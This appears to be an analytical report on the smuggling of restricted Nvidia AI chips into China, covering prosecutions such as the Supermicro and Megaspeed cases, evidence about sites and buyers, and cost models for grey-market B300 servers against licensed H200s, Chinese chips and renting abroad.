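In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, the sales executive Steven Chang and the contractor Willy Sun in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the case held about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the only specific amount they say arrived there is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. The case was still before the courts in November 2026.

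Tom's Hardware writes that Alibaba obtained the $510 million worth of servers. At the B200 price we used to estimate the power needs of the Thai company OBON, that would buy about 1,500 servers, or 12,000 chips. At Epoch AI's average price, it would buy about 16,000 chips. If Alibaba received them all, this is the largest known delivery to a single Chinese buyer. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Alibaba denied ever having diverted restricted chips. The denial came after the US put its Singapore unit on a trade blacklist in November.

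Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The case against Megaspeed is based on the difference, which is Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips. These chips might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage, in transit or in data centres that the inspectors had not visited.

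Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ties to company under spying probe*. Nvidia may have found the missing chips after its earlier count. But a list of serial numbers and locations would be much more convincing than Huang's assurance, particularly since he had denied for years that chips were being smuggled.

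Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on an internal block list by the summer of 2025. Megaspeed still received more than $800 million worth of technology with Nvidia chips over roughly the next eight months, according to shipping records cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. This suggests that Nvidia had poor control over where its chips went, but it doesn't show that these chips reached China.

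US authorities have investigated Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department now leads the investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so it needs a licence to buy advanced American technology. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) says the department is likely to refuse such a licence. The stated reason for the listing was a "significant risk" that Megaspeed was or would become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that it had diverted anything. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

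Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the listing will have much effect. It lacks a provision extending it to chips made abroad, and most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, other US rules already cover those chips wherever they are made. Either way, the listing affects only Megaspeed's future purchases.

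One much larger claim about Megaspeed looks doubtful. Tom's Hardware cites a report that one of the company's former executives helped smuggle $7.5 billion worth of hardware, or about 240,000 GPUs. Megaspeed's recorded imports total only about $5.4 billion, even including the later $800 million. If the claim is true, some of the chips must have come from other companies or from unrecorded imports.

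### What is known about single sites and buyers

National totals and export cases mostly concern chips on their way to China. Evidence about where the chips ended up is much rarer and varies in quality. In the table, "filed" means that an owner or buyer recorded the hardware in its own documents, and "alleged" covers claims by prosecutors, brokers and anonymous sources.

| Site or buyer | Hardware | Chips | Status |
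|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global's buyers, possibly several | H100s | 1,776 | Proven, on the strength of the plea deal |
| Chinese universities and institutes | Various restricted chips | 56 | Filed |
| Shanghai site | 32 H200 servers | 256 | Filed |
| Shanghai site | One GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | Filed |
| Shanghai site | One "GB200 server" | Up to 72 | Filed |
| A broker's customer | One order, 2024 | 2,000 | Alleged |
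| An electrical appliance company | H100 servers for $120 million | 2,400 | Alleged |
| DeepSeek | Blackwell chips | Several thousand | Alleged, and disputed by Nvidia |
| Alibaba | Servers for $510 million | 12,000 to 16,000 | Alleged, and Alibaba denies diverting chips |
| Some three dozen sites in western China | Restricted Nvidia chips | 115,000 | Planned |

The only case in the table that ended in a plea deal does not identify a site. In that case, Hao Global bought thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo over eight months, in a scheme that began in October 2024, according to The Wire China. The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

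The figures for universities come from the research group C4ADS (2026), which searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Even if one institution had bought all the chips, they would fill only seven servers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. The records show that restricted chips reach Chinese researchers, but they provide little evidence about large data centres.

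The Shanghai site's hardware is the best documented, because The Straits Times drew on loan filings and trade records. In May 2025, one of the companies there received a shipment worth $11 million, at $264,108 a unit. That would be about 42 servers, which may include some of the 32 with H200s. Another company at the site pledged Supermicro and Dell servers, with chips of the H100's generation, for a loan of 200 million yuan (about $28 million). Even if those servers were worth twice as much as the loan, there would be only about 210 of them. The known hardware at the site is therefore probably no more than about 2,500 chips.

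The site's operators may have hoped for far more. Their construction plans specify a level of processing power that would be hard to achieve with Chinese chips on the available electricity. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had shown investors a picture of the site as its largest data centre, but has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips there. It is unclear whether the US had approved the shipments of Supermicro and Dell servers.

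The alleged orders are larger. A broker who calls himself William arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s to the appliance company. The order was big enough that Nvidia inspected the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. A broker known as Mike handled 4,800 chips, possibly for several customers. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that participants in eight smuggling networks showed journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million per network. At William's price of $50,000 per chip, $100 million would buy 2,000 chips. Brokers have reasons to boast, but several describe sales on this scale.

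The allegation about DeepSeek would be more significant if true, because its sources say the company used thousands of chips to train one model. The only evidence for it is anonymous testimony, and DeepSeek did not respond when asked about it, according to The Standard. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. So 4,000 B200s would equal about 10,000 H100s, many times the power of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

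The western Chinese sites are the weakest evidence, because 115,000 is the number of chips operators planned to install. That would be about a quarter of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate.

### From a national total to a cluster

Most known sales and shipments are far smaller than a large cluster would need. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many sellers told the Wall Street Journal that they had dozens a month. C4ADS found 50 shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025, with an average value of about $268,000, roughly the price of one server. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. They seized another 30 in October, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips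 suspected of violating export controls* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 chips needs 1,250 servers, about 17 times as many as in the larger seizure.

But a few large schemes may supply most of the chips even if most deals are small. On Epoch AI's list, two of the twelve cases account for nearly all of the computing power. A smuggler who sends $510 million worth of servers to China within weeks is unlikely to sell them all one at a time. Shipments this large make large clusters possible, though the servers could still go to dozens of medium-sized buyers.

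Nobody has publicly documented a smuggled cluster of 10,000 chips, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Loan filings, procurement records and exposed monitoring programs, like the one in China Telecom's network, would not reveal a cluster owned by a rich technology company that pays cash and secures its servers. Such a company could also mix smuggled servers with Nvidia chips it bought legally, which would make the smuggled servers harder to recognise.

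The lack of evidence counts more against a cluster of 100,000 chips than against a smaller one. Its owner would need more than a fifth of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, and about 184 megawatts of power even if the chips were H100s. Hundreds of people would probably have to know about it. Such a cluster could exist, but we would expect a credible allegation of one by now. The largest credible allegation concerns a buyer with about 16,000 chips.

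Smuggled clusters of a few thousand chips seem likely, because several brokers describe orders of around 2,000 and a buyer who spends $100 million on matching servers presumably wants to connect at least some of them. A cluster of 10,000 is plausible, mainly because of the servers that Alibaba allegedly received, though the company could have put them all in one building or divided them among many. If the Supermicro case goes to trial, evidence about where those servers went could help establish whether such a cluster exists, more than a more precise national total would.

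## What a smuggled server is worth

Nvidia says that smuggled data centres fail economically as well as technically. Whether a smuggled server earns back its cost depends on how much useful work it does, but even more on when its owner bought it. The Chinese price of a server with eight B300s rose more than fivefold in about a year, so a late buyer could lose a lot of money on a machine that would have been a bargain a year earlier.

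### What sellers ask in China

| Date | Price in China | Source of the price | US or international price at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | Industry sources | $500,000 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | Industry sources | $550,000 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | Chip traders | Nearly $400,000 |
| About September 2026 | 13 to 15 million yuan | Traders' later recollections | – |
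| October 2026 | 19 to 20 million yuan | Press reports and an offer | $600,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 20 to 23 million yuan | Asking prices | $500,000 to $1.2 million |

The first two prices come from Reuters' sources, as published in The Standard, and the June price is from the Financial Times, as reported by James. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the Financial Times later gave a price of $2.8 million for October. It calls the machine a rack, but the price only makes sense for an eight-GPU server. For November, Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites three resellers who told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at about 22 million yuan for several weeks. We convert at 7 yuan to the dollar up to April and at 6.7 from September, roughly the rates in news reports.

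None of the November prices comes from a confirmed sale. One trader in Shenzhen phoned his suppliers and quoted the Washington Post's reporters 20 million yuan, while other stalls asked for $3 million to $3.4 million, according to The Insider. Traders there keep the goods in warehouses and show them only to customers who have paid in advance. The New York Post could not verify the servers it saw advertised on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People in the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

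There may also be very few sales at these prices. One Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through his channels, both to buy and to rent.

A university purchase allows a rare comparison of asking prices with prices paid. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a procurement result on 21 October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. At that price, eight would cost about 3.5 million yuan. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that an eight-GPU H200 server was on offer that month for more than 6 million yuan. The server's other components explain some of the gap, but buyers may well be paying less than sellers ask.

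The apparent premium depends on which US price we compare with. The table uses a Chinese price of 20 million yuan, or $3 million.

| US or international price | Where it comes from | Chinese price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Financial Times, June | 7.5 |
| $550,000 | Reuters, April | 5.5 |
| $600,000 | Financial Times, October | 5 |
| $770,000 | Cheapest US listings, November | 3.9 |
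| $1.2 million | Most expensive US listings, November | 2.5 |

The $400,000 figure is probably out of date, and the most expensive listings may include better parts or a large dealer's margin. We use the $600,000 figure because it is fairly recent and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, independently put the US price at $500,000 to $600,000. On that basis, the Chinese price is about five times the normal price.

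The premium was much smaller in 2025. In July, B200 servers cost about 50% more in China than in the United States. The first B300 servers cost 4 million yuan (about $570,000), only 14% more than the US price. Nvidia didn't support those servers either.

### The cost of an hour of useful work

A server's price matters less than what its owner pays for each hour in which a GPU does useful work. That cost is

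*c* = (*P* + *R* + *S* + *E*) / (8 × *H* × *A*),

where *P* is the purchase price, *R* the cost of repairs, *S* the cost of spare servers and *E* the cost of electricity. *H* is the server's life in hours and *A* its availability, the share of time in which it does useful work.

We assume a life of four years, or 35,040 hours, and consider a good case and a poor one:

1. In the good case, availability is 95%. The server needs one GPU repair a year at a tenth of the chip's price, which adds 5% to the purchase price over four years. Spares add another 10%.
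2. In the poor case, availability is 70%, about what we estimated for a 10,000-chip training job with frequent failures and slow restarts. The server needs four repairs a year, which add 20%, and spares add another 20%.
3. In both cases the server needs 20.9 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. At an assumed 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs 440,000 yuan over four years.

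At April's price, a working GPU-hour costs 32 yuan in the good case, which is (7 + 0.35 + 0.7 + 0.44) million yuan divided by 8 × 35,040 × 0.95 hours.

| Time of purchase | Price | Cost per hour, good case | Cost per hour, poor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 19 yuan ($2.70) | 31 yuan ($4.40) |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 32 yuan ($4.60) | 52 yuan ($7.50) |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million yuan | 97 yuan ($14.40) | 159 yuan ($23.80) |

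The real costs are higher because the formula leaves out the building, the network, staff and interest. It also assumes that someone in China can repair a B300, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. Still, a buyer from late 2025 whose servers break down constantly pays less per useful hour than a buyer from April whose servers almost never do.

In April 2026, B300 servers in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to The Standard. At that rent, a 7-million-yuan server would earn back its price in 37 months if it never broke down and cost nothing to run. Under our assumptions about repairs, spares and electricity, it would take just under four years in the good case and more than seven in the poor one.

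April's rent works out at 32.5 yuan per GPU-hour, almost exactly the cost in the good case. So a careful owner who bought in April could roughly break even over four years, before paying for the building and staff. An owner with poor availability would lose a lot of money, as Nvidia predicts. But an owner who bought the same server a few months earlier for 4 million yuan could cover our listed costs even in the poor case.

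Buying at November's price is much harder to justify. At April's rent, it would take almost ten years to earn back the 22 million yuan purchase price. To cover our good-case costs over four years, the rent would have to be about 565,000 yuan a month, three times what it was in April. Rents in China have risen, but it is unclear whether they have tripled. A Financial Times survey reported by James found in June that they matched or exceeded US rates, whereas Chinese customers had previously paid less because smuggled chips were plentiful. One reseller said in early December that B300 rents had gone up by nearly 10% since mid-November.

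In the United States, by contrast, the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 in late October to $7.19 about a month later, according to figures from the tracking firm Liquid Compute in Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent eight B300s there for about six years, probably longer than the chips will be useful.

### Missing support and scarcity

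We can use the same formula to separate the cost of missing support from the extra cost of buying in China. Each row below describes a server that is bought in late November 2026 and lasts four years, with the US price at $600,000. We assume a warranty covers all repairs for all four years.

| Server | Cost per working GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| US price, warranty, 95% availability | $2.70 |
| US price, no warranty, 95% availability | $2.80 |
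| US price, no warranty, 70% availability | $4.60 |
| Chinese price, no warranty, 95% availability | $14.40 |
| Chinese price, no warranty, 70% availability | $23.80 |

Missing support adds between 10 cents and about $1.90 to the hourly cost at the US price. Paying the Chinese price adds between $11.60 and $19.20, at least ten times as much. Even if we have underestimated the effect of missing support by half, the high purchase price is a much bigger problem for the owner.

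The lack of support should also make a smuggled server cheaper, since a rational buyer would pay less for a machine without a warranty. The scarcity premium (the part of the price due to short supply) is therefore somewhat larger than the gap between Chinese and US prices. The price also has to cover transport, middlemen and the risk of arrest.

Nvidia refused throughout to support these servers, so missing support can't explain why their price rose. The normal price rose only about 20%, from $500,000 to $600,000. The rest of the increase must come from changes in supply and demand inside China.

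Enforcement reduced supply first. The US tightened enforcement at the end of 2025, the Supermicro prosecution followed in March, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. James reports that this closed the routes traders had relied on. Meanwhile, Chinese customs officers were blocking H200s that the US had approved, so buyers could not switch to legal chips. Later in the year, Nvidia cut the number of authorised buyers in Asia by more than half.

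Chinese AI companies needed more chips just as the supply was shrinking. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the world's token usage, a measure of how much text AI models process, rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% a year later. The Standard also reports that usage of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Rising memory prices also made all AI hardware more expensive.

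The older chips rose in price too, which suggests a general shortage of Nvidia hardware in China. An A100 server went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. The H200 server offered for more than 6 million yuan in October cost about three times as much as a year earlier.

Most of the rise in prices came before the US rule of 16 November on renting chips abroad, though traders blamed the latest increases on tighter US controls. CNA's source said that Blackwell servers were already on offer for more than 20 million yuan by the end of October. Traders may have anticipated the rule, which lawyers describe as long-awaited. Its effects are clearer outside China, where sellers put thousands of B300s on the market after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. Many of these had apparently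 been meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Because a legal barrier separates the two markets, a chip that is hard to sell in Malaysia can be out of stock in Shenzhen.

Sellers ask about 21 million yuan for a B300 server and 6 million for an H200 server. The ratio between these prices almost exactly matches the ratio between the chips' peak performance, which is 3.54. We would expect this if buyers are paying for computing power and do not think that a B300 is much harder to keep running, but the evidence is weak because the asking prices are approximate.

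### Licensed H200s

The best legal substitute for a smuggled server is one with H200s. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per chip, or 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module, according to Newsmax's *Nvidia Sounds Out TSMC for 2M China H200 Chip Orders* (2025). The grey-market equivalent had no warranty and cost more than 1.75 million yuan, about 17% more. Buyers presumably paid the premium because they could not get the legal version.

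The US rule of January 2026 allows these exports case by case. Its conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of a chip to China and Macau, set at half of what the seller ships to US customers, and a requirement that the buyer screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips must also pass testing in the United States and face a 25% tariff on the way, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

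Far more chips have received American approval than have arrived:

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026, by December 2025 | Over 2 million |
| Licences sought, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Licences granted in the same period | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | About 89,000 (our estimate) |
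| Reported to have reached mainland China | About 10,000 each for several companies |

The licence figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and include AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent got permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it asked for, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026).

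Deliveries had still not started by May, and in July a Commerce Department official said that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). We estimated 89,000 chips by dividing Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October by the planned price of $27,000 per chip. This figure is rough because the sales may include other chips of the H200's generation and customers may have paid a different price.

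The main obstacle for most of the year was Beijing, which did not want Chinese companies to become more dependent on American chips. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

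If H200s were freely available at the licensed price, nobody should pay 22 million yuan for a B300 server. Enough H200 modules to match its peak performance would cost about 5.3 million yuan. The buyer would also need the other server parts, more networking and more electricity, but these would not cost another 16 million. The H200 stockpile in Hong Kong alone is larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. A buyer who pays the November price is therefore betting that Beijing will keep most of those H200s out of the mainland.

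### Chinese chips

Huawei and other Chinese companies are expected to supply up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for well over 5 million, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Huawei would supply about 1.6 million, Alibaba and Baidu about a million together, and Cambricon 300,000. Many of these chips are much weaker than a B300, so they would provide less computing power than their number suggests. Demand could also more than double in 2027.

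A company with software written for Nvidia's chips also has to adapt it to run on Chinese ones. James writes that Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is well behind Nvidia's CUDA. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. But he said that Nvidia's chips were no longer the only way to do top-level AI work. China Telecom's TeleChat2 models were trained on Huawei chips, which supports his point.

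Chinese chips are probably a better substitute in inference than in training, because a finished model needs less adapting than a large training program. Huawei markets its Ascend 950PR, launched in March 2026, for inference. In April some large Chinese technology companies were scrambling to buy Huawei's chips after seeing signs from a new model that the chips could perform very well, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. The chips' lower efficiency matters less in a country with plenty of electricity, as Jensen Huang has argued.

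This competition should eventually limit what buyers will pay for a smuggled server. Huawei said in September that its next chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and Freedom Bunker reports that large companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Chinese suppliers. In late 2026, though, the Chinese makers could not meet demand, so a buyer willing to use a Huawei chip might not be able to get one.

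The weaker chips that Nvidia can still legally export have the same problem. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a total list price above $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. Orders have since passed 6 million, at least twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. The cards are cheap but mostly suit simpler work.

### Renting abroad before and after November 2026

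Until recently, large Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad instead. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle, and Moonshot discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the Bureau now considers supplying chips for such rentals to have been illegal since October 2023. Few of the companies involved seem to have believed at the time that it was illegal.

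The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure in the original export rules. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 210 B300s by our calculation. Operators already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers foreign companies that use the chips to train models for Chinese customers.

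The threshold might still let a startup rent a few dozen B300s abroad, but summaries of the rule differ on whether it applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If it applies to the total, a few startups could reach it. Nvidia has also reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to customers outside China, although Nvidia has not confirmed this.

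We can use rents to estimate the most a buyer should pay for a smuggled B300 server instead of renting one. We assume that the rent stays the same for four years, which probably makes our estimate too high, since rents usually fall as newer chips arrive.

| Alternative | Rent per GPU-hour | Most worth paying, good case | Most worth paying, poor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting in China, April 2026 | 32.5 yuan | 7.1 million yuan | 4.2 million yuan |
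| Renting at the US rate, late November 2026 | 48 yuan | 10.8 million yuan | 6.4 million yuan |
| The US rate plus 50% | 72 yuan | 16.4 million yuan | 9.8 million yuan |

The last row allows for higher prices for Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reports that a source told CNBC about a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a customer from elsewhere. Even if a Chinese company had to pay 50% more in rent for four years, it should not pay more than about 16 million yuan for a smuggled server. So the November price makes little sense for anyone who can still rent abroad.

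### Who still buys, and what can go wrong

These limits matter only to buyers who have the alternatives. An AI company that is turning customers away and can't find a server to rent may earn more from a server than renting one would cost. Other buyers may need the hardware in China for security reasons or want it quickly. One Shenzhen seller told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years, so some of the demand isn't Chinese.

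Many customers have given up on buying servers, and the resellers told the South China Morning Post that clients were increasingly leasing them inside China instead. Leasing spares clients the purchase price and some of the risk. A trader named Wu said that demand would be very low above a certain price, and that this was bad for business.

Few servers may sell at the top prices, even though the profits are large. Hindustan Times quotes a trader's claim that people in the business had earned about $15 million a month. The gap between the US and Chinese prices is about $2.4 million per server, so a single trader who kept all of it could earn $15 million a month from six or seven servers. Several middlemen probably share the gap, so the number of servers would be higher. The trader also expected the existing supply to run out within two or three months.

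A buyer who pays in advance also risks getting nothing. If a share *q* of the servers paid for never arrives because of fraud or customs seizures, each working server effectively costs *P* / (1 − *q*). At a price of 22 million yuan, losing one server in ten raises the cost to 24.4 million, and losing one in four raises it to 29.3 million. A large company can reduce this risk by insisting on tests before it pays, but a small buyer in a seller's market may not have that option.

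Sanctions are a different kind of risk because the damage doesn't depend on the number of servers. A Chinese company with large foreign operations could lose access to American technology over a few million dollars' worth of hardware, whereas a small local company has much less to lose. Many technology companies therefore keep Nvidia hardware off their books. If they rent from a little-known local company, that company bears more of the risk and will presumably charge for it.

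Resale value can matter more than any of this. So far we have assumed that a server is worth nothing after four years, but most owners' hardware gained value in 2026. Someone who paid 4 million yuan for a B300 server in late 2025 could have used it for a year and then asked five times as much. At that price, the owner would have made a profit even if the server had been broken half the time.

A buyer in late November can't count on the same luck. Eight B300s that work 95% of the time for a year would cost about 3.2 million yuan to rent at the US rate. To match that, someone who buys the server for 22 million yuan would have to resell it a year later for about 19 million, after allowing for electricity and repairs. If Beijing let in the H200s from Hong Kong and the server's price fell by half, the owner would lose 11 million yuan in a year, or about $25 per useful GPU-hour, which would matter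 far more than the server's availability.

### Loans against restricted servers

Some Chinese lenders have accepted this risk, including those that lent against hardware at the Shanghai site. Firms linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, financed $270 million of AI servers for data centres in China, according to a headline in Hindustan Times. It is unclear how much of that hardware was restricted.

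If the GB300 rack in Shanghai was the only security for the bank's loan of 96 million yuan, the bank lent 1.33 million yuan for each of the rack's 72 GPUs. If a B300's price is taken as an eighth of its server's, that is about half of what a B300 cost in late November 2026, but a third more than it cost in June. The loan might have been cautious or reckless, depending on when the bank made it and what a GB300 rack would sell for.

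The loans are better evidence that restricted servers have resale value in China than that they run well in large clusters. Borrowers usually repay from what the servers earn, so lenders have a reason to care whether the hardware works. But a bank that expects prices to keep rising may be satisfied if it can seize and sell the servers, which Chinese law allows.

Borrowing also adds to the cost per hour. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, a loan of 22 million yuan costs 1.1 million yuan in interest in the first year, or about $2.50 for each useful GPU-hour in the good case. An owner in the United States pays only slightly more than that for the server, spares and electricity combined.
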